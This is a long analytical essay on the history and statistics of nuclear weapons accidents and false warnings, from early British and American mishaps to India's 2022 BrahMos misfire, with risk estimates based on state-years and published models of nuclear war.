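The clearest early example of a crude design is British. In 1958, six years after its first test, Britain put into service a small number of interim megaton-range bombs called Violet Club. Each bomb held so much uranium that its designers filled the hollow core with thousands of steel balls to keep the uranium from being squeezed together in an accident. Crews had to remove the balls before the aircraft flew, which left the bomb without its main protection when a crash was most likely. Britain soon replaced the weapon. Violet Club resembles the Iraqi design that alarmed United Nations inspectors, though Britain had experienced scientists and a stable government.

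Britain's control of its nuclear forces could also be loose after its first years as a nuclear state. On 26 October 1962, the head of Bomber Command extended a routine exercise and later brought his nuclear forces to within 15 minutes of launch. Neither the defence minister nor the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had authorized this. Four days earlier, Macmillan had agreed not to put NATO on alert because he did not want to provoke the Soviet Union.

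France had been a nuclear state for little more than a year when several generals tried to seize power in Algiers in April 1961. It was then testing its bombs in the Algerian desert, and Sagan says officials rushed that month's test to keep the device from rebellious units. If so, firing it may have been safer than leaving it where it was. The danger came from the rebellion and from the decision to keep a bomb in a territory at war, and an experienced nuclear state in the same position would have faced a similar choice.

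In October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, China flew a missile with a live warhead across its own territory. Political turmoil explains the timing better than inexperience does, because Marshal Nie knew what could go wrong. Such launches were also not limited to new nuclear states. The Thor missiles that failed at Johnston Island in 1962 were carrying warheads for nuclear tests, about 17 years after the first American test. But the United States ran those tests over a remote part of the Pacific, while China's missile flew over inhabited land.

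The Soviet record is too thin to compare with any of these, and nobody can say whether the Soviet Union had its worst accidents in its first ten years as a nuclear state or its last ten. In its list of close calls, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes that the Soviets had as many mishaps as the Americans, but this is a guess. Some of what outsiders do know came out very late. In October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. Wright says that its captain, out of contact with Moscow, decided to fire a nuclear torpedo and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, overruled him. American officials did not learn for decades that the submarine carried such a weapon.

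### Inexperience, size, alert and design

Four explanations are hard to separate in this record. The American total was highest in the second decade, whereas it should have been highest at the start if inexperience were the main cause. Still, the fall in the rate per warhead suggests that practice, better rules and safer designs helped.

The growth of the US arsenal explains part of the rise in accidents after 1955 but not the fall after 1968. The United States still had about 24,000 warheads in 1980, ten times as many as in 1955, but the official list contains only one accident in the twelve years after 1968.

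The alert level fits the timing of the accidents better. At least eight of the 32 accidents involved weapons on alert or crews practising for it, and all eight happened between 1958 and 1968. They include a bomber that caught fire on a runway during an exercise, an air defence missile that burned while ready to launch within two minutes, and the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. Many of the others happened while aircraft were transporting weapons. When the air force stopped flying armed bombers around the clock, it removed one of the main ways a bomb could be lost or burned. Weapon designs were improving in the same years, so the list can't show how much of the fall in accidents is due to each change.

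Crude design had mixed effects on safety. The simplest American bombs had a removable core, which made them safer in a crash than the more advanced weapons that replaced them, but Britain's Violet Club was crude and dangerous. Safety depended on whether the nuclear material was in place and how the weapon would behave in a fire or a crash.

The incidents repeatedly involved new equipment rather than new nuclear states. In 1960, a radar in Greenland that had recently begun work reported "echoes from the moon" as a missile attack. In October 1962, the Laredo radar was hours or days old, and testing of the Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom was unfinished. In December 1964, two airmen went to repair the security system of a Minuteman silo in South Dakota. They had no fuse puller, so one of them used a screwdriver. *Appendix 2.2 Minuteman IB Broken Arrow December 1964* (University of Arkansas Press,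 2016) recounts that he was reinserting the fuse for the third time when something exploded in the launch tube. A small rocket had fired, and the part of the missile containing the warhead fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo.

A nuclear state becomes inexperienced again in some respect each time it fields a new missile, radar or submarine. The United States fielded new systems constantly in its second decade as a nuclear power, while keeping thousands of weapons ready to use. A new nuclear state that keeps a few old-fashioned bombs in a vault might avoid most of this danger for years. Its risk would rise when it modernized, even if it had owned nuclear weapons for a generation.

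This weakens the pessimists' claim that new nuclear states are especially dangerous, and it is at least as damaging to Waltz's reassurance that the old ones coped. At Goldsboro, the United States avoided a nuclear explosion because a switch that had failed elsewhere happened to work.

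## What has happened in the later nuclear states

Sagan predicted that new nuclear states would run into safety problems once they deployed complete weapons. As far as outsiders know, none of the five later nuclear states has had an accidental nuclear explosion. But in March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake.

### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

Shortly after sunset on 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's military located the missile near Sirsa, in northern India. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary writes that it flew south-west at high altitude, turned right towards the border and crashed near the small Pakistani city of Mian Channu less than seven minutes after launch. According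 to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*, it travelled about 200 kilometres, more than 100 of them over Pakistan. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Pakistan's military called it "certainly unarmed". It is less clear whether the BrahMos has any nuclear role. Some news reports call it nuclear-capable, and Pakistani analysts such as Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, have linked it to the command that runs India's nuclear forces. Western specialists who estimate the size of those forces described the missile that crashed as conventional. India never disclosed which variant it was (Kadidal, 2022). Even if the BrahMos is large enough to carry a nuclear warhead, there is no firm public evidence that India has built one to fit it, but Pakistani officers watching a BrahMos on radar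 can't be sure that India hasn't.

India said nothing about the launch for two days. Pakistan's military briefed journalists on 10 March, and the next day India's defence ministry admitted it and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Under a 1991 agreement, each country must promptly investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace and inform the other's air force "without delay". Clary cites press accounts that the Indian army did not use its hotline to the Pakistani army. He suggests that India may not have known where the missile had gone, or may have hoped Pakistan would not notice.

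Pakistan reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put its front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. According to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire*, senior Pakistani officers first thought that a test missile meant for an Indian firing range had gone astray. Other accounts suggest that Pakistan considered retaliating, and perhaps prepared to, until its people examined the crash site and found little damage. It publicly condemned India's "callousness and ineptitude" and asked for a joint investigation, but took no military action.

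### What went wrong on the launcher

India's explanation kept changing. On 11 March it cited "routine maintenance". Four days later the defence minister told parliament it was "routine maintenance and inspection", and a large Indian newspaper then reported that a simulation exercise had gone wrong. By 23 August the air force no longer blamed a technical malfunction. It announced that a court of inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them.

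More details came out because one of the three officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. A government lawyer told the judges in March 2023 that the launch could have led to "a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation* (2023). The judges refused to suspend the dismissal while they considered the case.

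The air force gave the court its account a year later. A convoy carrying live missiles was due to move as part of an inspection. Cables called combat connectors still joined the missiles to a junction box on the launch vehicle, and the convoy commander did not make sure they were disconnected before the move. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the crew knew about the connectors but failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". The launcher's commander was probably practicing a launch, which would have been harmless with the missiles disconnected. That would fit the newspaper's story about a simulation.

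Sharma replied that the procedures did not make clear whether the combat crew or the operations officer had to disconnect the missiles after a check. He said his superior had changed the plan from one missile to three without telling him. He also complained that the air force had no criteria for selecting operations officers and gave them limited training before putting them in charge of launchers. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute, quotes him as accusing two other officers of overriding safety messages on the screen and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon.

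Sharma had reason to shift the blame, while the air force had reason to keep it on three individuals. Nobody has settled the matter in public. The government decided that a court martial would be "inexpedient", partly because the case was sensitive. Delhi High Court's *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India* (2025) records that in April 2025, more than two years after Sharma sued, neither side had filed its written submissions.

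Sagan would have predicted much of this. The Indian air force investigated itself, punished three officers, and has not said publicly whether it fixed the procedure. The inquiry may still have been right about the officers. India's courts also let a dismissed officer contradict the air force in public, which is hard to imagine in North Korea.

### How dangerous the launch was

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* called the Indian launch almost certainly the first time that one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile at another. Clary thought it stood out even beside the poor American record. When an American Pershing 2 missile misfired during maintenance in Germany in 1985, it stayed clamped to its launcher. Scientific American presented the Indian accident as an example of how complex technology can lead to disaster in unexpected ways, which is Perrow's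 argument. The accident is a poor example of a normal accident because, on the air force's account, people skipped a step and then someone gave a launch command, and nothing interacted in a way that was hard to foresee. It is much better evidence for Sagan's claims about confused responsibility and slow admission of mistakes.

Optimists can point to Pakistan's restraint, which is how Waltz expected leaders to behave. A single missile fired at a small city on a quiet evening made no sense as the start of a nuclear war, so Pakistan's leaders had good reason to wait and find out what it was. The Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement* records that Pakistan's military publicly said it was not attributing any intention to India.

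The calm was also partly due to timing. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory, and Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot. India reportedly threatened a missile attack if Pakistan harmed him. If India had accidentally launched the BrahMos that week, Pakistan would probably have thought India was carrying out the threat. Pakistan might well have fired missiles back, though it would still have had no good reason to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

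Some Pakistanis, including Kazmi and Hassan, still do not accept that India's launch was an accident. Their case is weak, because the launch embarrassed India, led it to dismiss its own officers, and brought it little obvious gain. But if informed people can doubt India's explanation two years later, an Indian government with ten minutes to explain an accidental nuclear explosion could not count on being believed.

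The accident does not show that India's nuclear missiles are equally easy to fire by mistake. They belong to a different command, and a crew that made the same mistakes with a missile stored apart from its warhead would launch it unarmed. If the warhead were attached, as it may be on the missiles in canisters, preventing a nuclear explosion would depend on the locks and switches inside the warhead.

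### The cases Sagan collected

Sagan was collecting Indian and Pakistani incidents long before 2022. In his 2001 article on South Asia, he describes an accident at a factory in Hyderabad on 4 January 2001. India's defence secretary was visiting to ask why the Milan, a conventional missile with a range of two kilometres, kept failing. The missile on display had a live warhead, and nobody had disconnected its electrical circuits. The plant manager accidentally touched the start button, and the missile killed the program's quality control officer and injured five other people.

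The Milan had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the accident closely resembles the one in 2022. Both happened while staff were dealing with an official inspection, and both involved a live missile that should have been disconnected. This suggests that what a missile factory learned in 2001 never reached the air force. Two cases in 21 years do not show that India is unusually careless, since it must have held thousands of inspections without a mishap.

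Sagan's other cases mostly concern false warning. In 1988 a huge ammunition dump blew up at Ojheri, near the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi, and some decision-makers feared that an Indian attack had begun. The most likely cause was a rocket that went off during loading, though some alleged sabotage. Pakistan could probably build a nuclear weapon by then, but Sagan does not report that it prepared one.

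Ten years later, just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. No attack came. Sagan found three proposed explanations for the warning. An F-16 may have strayed into or near Pakistani airspace, or the officers may have mistaken an Israeli cargo plane carrying the Israeli prime minister's armoured Cadillacs for a threat. They may also have invented or exaggerated the threat to push Sharif into testing while the United States was urging him not to. Better radar would help with the first two problems, but it would not stop officials from deliberately misleading their leader.

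Only one of the cases directly involved nuclear forces. In 1999, Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir near Kargil, and more than a thousand soldiers died in the fighting. Indian officials believed that Pakistan had taken the first steps towards alerting its nuclear forces. India's army chief said that some of the activity was at sites where Pakistan had earlier tested a missile. The claim comes from Pakistan's opponent in the war, so it needs caution. If it is true, Pakistan was preparing for war at its test sites, much as the American air force had at Vandenberg in 1962, and India could easily have mistaken a test launch for an attack. The two countries agreed in 1999 to announce missile tests in advance, but the agreement covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

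Sagan also found that the country had trouble hiding its weapons. Indian intelligence officers worked out where Pakistan planned to put its M-11 missiles by looking for the communication terminals nearby. At the Sargodha missile base, road crews had built wide roundabouts outside the special garages, much as Soviet engineers had built wide curves near their silos.

Neither India nor Pakistan had an independent body that could make the weapons organizations fix safety problems. In India, the head of the atomic energy regulator lost his job after identifying safety problems at power reactors, and the director of the main nuclear weapons laboratory appointed the board that was supposed to check the laboratory's safety. Neither state then had a program for screening the people who handle nuclear weapons. The American program removed between 2.5 and 5 per cent of previously approved people each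 year. At that rate, a state with a thousand custodians and no screening would leave 25 to 50 unsuitable people in place every year. Pakistani officials have since described a screening program.

Sagan concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the pessimists. He was right that Indian and Pakistani organizations make the same kinds of mistakes as American ones. But he had searched for failures and found only a handful, and no nuclear weapon is known to have been damaged or nearly fired in any of them. Waltz could have accepted all these incidents and still argued that the new states were doing no worse than the old ones had.

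### A hoax call, a helicopter and a submarine

The incidents since 2001 follow much the same pattern. In late November 2008, while India was still fighting the gunmen who had attacked Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan placed its air force on high alert for about a day, until diplomats established that the minister had not called. Pakistani journalists later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison. There was no report that Pakistan moved any nuclear weapons, but the call gave the head of a nuclear-armed government a false warning that no radar or coded lock could have prevented.

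India's most serious mistake in the 2019 crisis with Pakistan was a small-scale false warning. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe India's bombing raid that February as the first by a nuclear state on another's undisputed territory. On 27 February, as Pakistani aircraft retaliated, an Indian air defence crew near Srinagar mistook one of India's own helicopters for an attacker and shot it down, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. The air force did not publicly admit the error until October, after a general election. No nuclear weapon was involved, but the crew, like the operators of a missile warning system, had to identify an approaching object within minutes while expecting an attack.

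In January 2018, an Indian newspaper reported that the *Arihant*, a nuclear-powered submarine and the first Indian vessel built to carry nuclear missiles, had been out of service for months. Someone had apparently left a hatch open, and seawater had flooded the propulsion compartment. India has never confirmed this, and there was no suggestion that the submarine had nuclear warheads on board at the time. If the report is accurate, the crew disabled the submarine within about a year of its entering service, which supports the point that new equipment tends to bring trouble.

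Pakistan's worst incidents have been attacks by militants. In May 2011, gunmen got into a naval air base in Karachi, destroyed two surveillance aircraft and held out for many hours. In August 2012, militants attacked the air base at Kamra, which some foreign analysts believed had a role in storing nuclear weapons, though Pakistan denied that any were there. In September 2014, attackers with help from inside the navy tried to seize a frigate in Karachi. As far as anyone outside Pakistan knows, none of these attackers came near a nuclear weapon. This partly supports the optimists, because storing warheads in pieces at secret sites protects them from attacks on air bases. The frigate attack is more troubling because the officers who helped had already passed whatever checks the navy applied.

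### The fighting of May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir in April 2025, India attacked nine targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. The fighting lasted 88 hours, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of India*, a page on a military reference site. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and there is no good evidence that either came close.

India fired BrahMos missiles in this conflict, this time deliberately. On 10 May it struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India was presumably aiming at the air base, but a Pakistani officer who saw missiles landing there could reasonably have wondered whether India was trying to destroy the nuclear command. That morning Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National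 Command Authority, which controls nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that a meeting was planned.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said two months later that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated, since he is a politician and was praising the American president for ending a dangerous war. But the difficulty of identifying a warhead in flight is real. In 2022 Pakistan learned that the BrahMos was unarmed by inspecting the wreckage, which nobody can do while a missile is still in the air. Uncertainty about whether the BrahMos has a nuclear role makes the judgement harder.

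After the strikes, many people online also falsely claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and that radiation was leaking. The Indian air force denied attacking the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The rumour did little damage because it came as the fighting ended.

After a strike near its nuclear headquarters, Pakistan replied with conventional weapons. This supports the optimists more than its restraint in 2022 does, because this time the attack was real and tensions were high. But both governments have now fought a missile war that stayed conventional, and Indian planners may be less careful about what they hit next time.

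### North Korea, Israel and South Africa

Most of what outsiders know about North Korean mishaps comes from failed missile tests, which other countries can watch. Most of North Korea's 2016 launches of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed. In April 2017 another missile failed soon after launch, and American analysts using satellite images concluded that it had crashed in the town of Tokchon and damaged several buildings. In March 2022 a missile blew up shortly after launch from an airfield near Pyongyang.

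None of these missiles is thought to have carried a nuclear warhead. Test failures are also weak evidence about safety, because states test missiles to find out what is wrong with them. The failures would matter much more if North Korea put a live warhead on a test missile, as China did in 1966. In September 2017 North Korea's foreign minister suggested that the country might test a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific. It has not done so, and the Tokchon crash illustrates why it shouldn't. There is no reliable public information about how North Korean soldiers handle warheads on the ground.

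Israel has had nuclear weapons for longer than any other later nuclear state and has no publicly recorded nuclear accidents, but military censors restrict what its press can report about them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison after describing the program to a British newspaper in 1986. In the best-known incident near an Israeli nuclear site, during the June 1967 war, an Israeli missile crew shot down a damaged Israeli aircraft as it strayed towards the reactor at Dimona. In April 2021, a Syrian anti-aircraft missile overshot its target and landed in the desert tens of kilometres from the same site. Neither incident involved a nuclear weapon, as far as is publicly known.

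South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and international inspectors then checked its account. Former officials have since talked about the program fairly freely, and none has described an accident with a weapon. Their statements are somewhat better evidence than Israel's silence, because they had less reason to hide an accident. But the government had destroyed most of the technical documents before the announcement, so nobody can check those statements against the full records.

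### What outsiders get to see

The way each incident became public helps explain which kinds are missing.

| Incident | Nuclear weapons involved? | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil alert, 1999 | Possibly | Indian officials accused Pakistan |
| Milan misfire, 2001 | No | A man died in front of the defence secretary |
| Hoax call, 2008 | None reported | Officials talked to the press |
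| *Arihant* flooding, reported 2018 | None reported on board | A newspaper report that India has not confirmed |
| Helicopter shot down, 2019 | No | The wreckage fell near a city; the air force admitted its error seven months later |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | No | The missile landed in Pakistan |

Most of these incidents happened where outsiders could see them, or involved people with a reason to talk. When a technician drops a warhead inside a guarded depot, no wreckage lands in a neighbouring country and no bereaved relative goes to the newspapers. A secretive state can therefore most easily hide the incidents from which we would learn most about nuclear safety. India also looks worse than its neighbours in the lists because it has a livelier press and courts where a dismissed officer can sue.

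Secrecy also makes it hard to test Sagan's prediction of trouble after deployment. In June 2026, The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* reported SIPRI's estimate that India had deployed some of its roughly 190 warheads, the first time SIPRI had counted any as deployed. IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* puts the number at 12 and adds that the Indian government has acknowledged neither the figure nor any change of doctrine. India's first announced submarine patrol was in 2018, so deployment may have begun years before SIPRI's estimate. Without knowing when it began, researchers would struggle to show whether accidents increased afterward.

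## What a record without an accidental detonation can and cannot show

The simplest evidence for the optimists is that no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, uses a broader record to argue against nuclear alarmism. He points out that since 1945 eight more states have built the bomb, and nuclear-armed states have been involved in innumerable crises and even wars, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon again. How reassuring this record is depends on how many chances there have been for something to go wrong.

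### Counting state-years

One way to count the chances is in state-years. A state-year is one state holding nuclear weapons for one year.

| State | Counted from | State-years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| **First five** | | **360** |
| Israel | about 1967 | 59 |
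| India | 1998 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| South Africa | about 1980, for about ten years | 10 |
| **Later five** | | **145** |

The later total rises to about 179 if we count India from its 1974 test and Pakistan from about 1988.

Doctors have a similar problem judging the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If something has not happened in N trials, and N is more than about 30, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/N. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication therefore can't rule out a true rate of 3 per cent.

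If the chance of an accident in any one state-year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of N state-years without an accident is (1 − p)^N. The rule approximates the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p that value is close to 3/N.

For the first five nuclear states, 3/360 is about 0.8 per cent a year, and for the later five, 3/145 is about 2 per cent. If each of the later states had a 2 per cent chance of accidental nuclear use per year, the chance of getting through 145 state-years without it would be only about one in twenty.

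Both groups have had zero cases, and the limits differ only because one group has had more time. The difference therefore doesn't show that the later states are more than twice as dangerous. The statistical paper *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against using the rule to compare medical treatments, because the results can be incoherent. An optimist can't conclude that the groups are equally safe, either. The true rate could be 0.01 per cent in one group and 0.5 per cent in the other, in either order, and we would probably still have seen no cases in either group.

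The count is also an imperfect test of the dispute, because the later nuclear states are not all new ones. Israel, which has long had nuclear weapons, accounts for 59 of the later group's 145 state-years. If we count only each state's first ten years, both groups of five have 50 state-years, and the upper limit for each is about 6 per cent a year, which would be an appalling level of risk. The absence of explosions therefore provides hardly any evidence on Waltz's question of whether new nuclear states do as well as the old ones did when they were new.

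Counting state-years also treats an American arsenal of 31,000 warheads and a North Korean arsenal of fifty as the same. This matters little for false warning but a good deal for fires and crashes. From 1950 to 1980, the United States accumulated nearly 600,000 warhead-years without an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if each of the later states had held its largest arsenal from the start, together they would have accumulated only about 16,000. By the rule of three, the chance of an explosion per warhead-year could be as high as one in 5,000 in the later states, but only about one in 200,000 in the American arsenal of that period. The later states may well be just as careful with each warhead, but they have not had enough warheads for long enough to show it.

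### How far the record should move us

Suppose an optimist thinks that a later nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental nuclear use each year, and a pessimist thinks it is 1 per cent. The chance of 145 state-years without accidental use is 0.87 if the optimist is right and 0.23 if the pessimist is right. The clean record is therefore about 3.7 times as likely on the optimist's view.

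The record supports the optimist's view, but not strongly. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the optimist's about a 79 per cent chance of being right. For the record to favour the optimist by twenty to one, the later states would need a total of about 330 state-years without an accidental detonation. The four that still have nuclear weapons add four state-years annually, so this would take until the early 2070s.

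A more moderate pessimist is even harder to refute. If she puts the yearly chance of an accidental detonation at 0.3 per cent, the clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely on the optimist's view as on hers.

The first five nuclear states have a longer record, which is stronger evidence. A record that long without an accidental detonation is about 26 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, so it would be hard to maintain that these states have run an average risk of 1 per cent a year. But the record doesn't show why they avoided a detonation, or whether a new nuclear state would have the same advantages.

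### How the risk grows with the number of states

Even a small yearly risk adds up over many states and decades. If each of n states has the same independent chance p of an accidental detonation each year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t). *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the average number of events per year, which gives nearly the same answer for small risks.

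| Assumed yearly chance per state | Nine states, fifty years | Eighteen states, fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 99% |

All three rates are consistent with the record. If we pool all 505 state-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent per state-year. So the absence of accidental use since 1945 is compatible with either a 4 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of such use over the next fifty years, even if no other state builds the bomb.

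The formula assumes that every state is equally risky, which is surely wrong. Suppose eight careful states each have a 0.01 per cent chance per year and one careless state has a 1 per cent chance. The total risk over fifty years is about 42 per cent, nearly all of it from the careless state. Adding nine more careful states would raise the risk only to about 44 per cent, while adding one more careless state would raise it to about 65 per cent. The total risk can therefore depend much more on which states get nuclear weapons than on how many do.

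McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, gives a reason to expect such differences. She observes that many leaders of new nuclear powers head personalistic regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do little to restrain them. Their overconfidence and other biases therefore have more influence on what the state does. This would matter most when a leader has to decide whether a warning is real, and much less in a physical accident such as a lorry fire.

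The assumption of independence is also wrong. A crisis can put several states on alert at once, as it did in October 1962, so bad years for one state tend to be bad years for its rivals. For a given average risk, this bunching makes it somewhat less likely that any accident will happen, but more likely that several things will go wrong together. States may also learn from one another's accidents. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* cautions against compounding yearly probabilities because the taboo against using nuclear weapons may strengthen each year it goes unbroken. This is plausible for deliberate attacks, but it is hard to see how a taboo would affect an electrical fault in a bomb.

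### Hostile pairs

A launch on false warning also requires an enemy that could plausibly attack. If French radar operators saw something strange over the English Channel, they would be unlikely to conclude that Britain had attacked. The number of hostile pairs of nuclear states is therefore a better guide to this risk than the number of nuclear states.

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of states from nine to eighteen more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 36 to 153. Most of these pairs are not hostile, and a new nuclear state with no nuclear-armed enemy adds no hostile pair. But states often build nuclear weapons because a rival has them or is about to get them, so new nuclear states may well come in clusters.

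Suppose that for each pair of hostile nuclear states in a region, the chance that either launches at the other on a false warning is 0.1 per cent a year. With two such states, the risk of a launch over fifty years is about 5 per cent. A third nuclear state hostile to both brings the number of pairs to three and the risk to about 14 per cent. With six mutually hostile states there are fifteen pairs, and the risk is about 53 per cent, more than ten times the risk with two states.

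The real figure might be lower, since a state with five enemies can't give each its full attention. It might be higher, because a government that detects a missile of uncertain origin may blame the wrong enemy. In Waltz's example, Libya is punished for someone else's attack, and being careful would not have protected it.

### Published estimates

Baum and colleagues searched the literature and found only nine studies that modelled or quantified the probability of nuclear war. Four modelled particular routes to war, and the others included a survey of the public's estimates.

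One of the nine, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. The researchers modelled the steps by which American officers handle an alarm. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates an attack, operators investigate in a Missile Display Conference. If a second type confirms it, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. The researchers assumed that Russia's procedure was similar. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm would pass each remaining step, and did this separately for crises and calm periods.

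The researchers' median estimate of the risk was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent. In the main version of the model, crises account for about half the total risk, although the researchers assumed that a crisis happens only about once in several decades and lasts 13 to 30 days.

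The weakest part of the model is its final step, which estimates how likely a leader is to launch in response to a false warning. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a false warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995, Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a possible American missile, and Russia did not launch. The researchers began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Updating on one case without a launch gives an average probability of one in three. The true probability could be that high, but the estimate mostly reflects the lack of data. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They also think the model may underestimate the total risk, because it leaves out many other things that could go wrong.

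They checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, during which neither country launched on a false warning. That record is long enough to reject only average estimates above about 8 per cent a year, so the model passed easily, as almost any model would have.

The model is more useful for identifying what affects the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that leaders had as much warning as they would of a land-based missile attack, the median estimate would fall by two-thirds. India and Pakistan share a border, so they cannot gain time this way. These points support Sagan's concern about short warning times, but we cannot apply the 0.9 per cent figure to South Asia, where warning systems and alert levels are different.

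Martin Hellman, who argues for applying the methods of reactor safety analysis to nuclear deterrence, divided the path to war in a similar way. According to Baum and colleagues, his 2008 model put the rate of events that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba at 0.06 a year, and the chance that such an event becomes a crisis at one in three. He based both figures on only three initiating events in the historical record. He then guessed that a crisis would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, and used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying the four figures gives a yearly risk of full-scale war between about 0.02 and 0.5 per cent.

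The Latecomer reports that in May 2024 prediction markets put the chance of a nuclear detonation by 2035, other than a test, at 20 per cent. This estimate covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and works out at roughly 2 per cent a year for the whole world. The bettors had no better record of nuclear explosions to learn from than anyone else.

In 2018, Baum and colleagues described 14 routes to nuclear war and compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to it. They declined to estimate the probability of nuclear war from these because they concluded it would require too much guesswork. An estimate would depend on how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

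### Luck or safeguards

Since there have been no accidental detonations to study, both sides have turned to near misses. A 2014 report from Chatham House, a research institute in London, concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had on several occasions prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. But Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that none had come truly close to nuclear use, and that the people in charge had nearly always been careful.

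In Arms Control Wonk (2019), Michael Krepon asked how so many serious accidents could have happened without a mushroom cloud, and whether every roll of the dice had come up seven. The answer depends on how likely each accident was to cause a nuclear explosion. If each of the 32 accidents on the official American list had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of getting through all of them without an explosion was only about 3 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was about 72 per cent, and no special luck was needed. We can't tell from the accidents which figure is right, and in several of them a nuclear explosion was impossible because the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb.

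To judge a near miss, we need to know how many barriers still stood between the incident and a disaster. Suppose that each remaining barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others. An incident that leaves one barrier then has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, while one that leaves three has a one in a thousand chance, though newspapers might call both close calls.

We also need to know whether someone designed the barrier for that purpose. A switch built to keep a bomb from arming in a crash is likely to work again in the next one. If a false alarm ends harmlessly because the officer on duty happens to be sceptical, his replacement may behave differently. We can reasonably call an escape lucky when it depended on something that nobody had arranged and that could easily have been different.

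| Incident | What prevented something worse | Had anyone designed it to? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro crash, 1961 | A switch set to "safe" | Yes, but the same kind had failed elsewhere |
| Loss of contact with Thule, 1961 | A radio call to the bomber overhead | Yes |
| Moorestown false alarm, 1962 | Nothing exploded in Tampa | No; both designed checks were out of action |
| Damascus silo explosion, 1980 | The safety features of the warhead | Yes |

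The cases don't all favour one side. The warhead's safety features worked at Damascus even though the explosion threw it out of the silo. At Moorestown, the United States was safe mainly because nobody was prepared to start a nuclear war over one missile.

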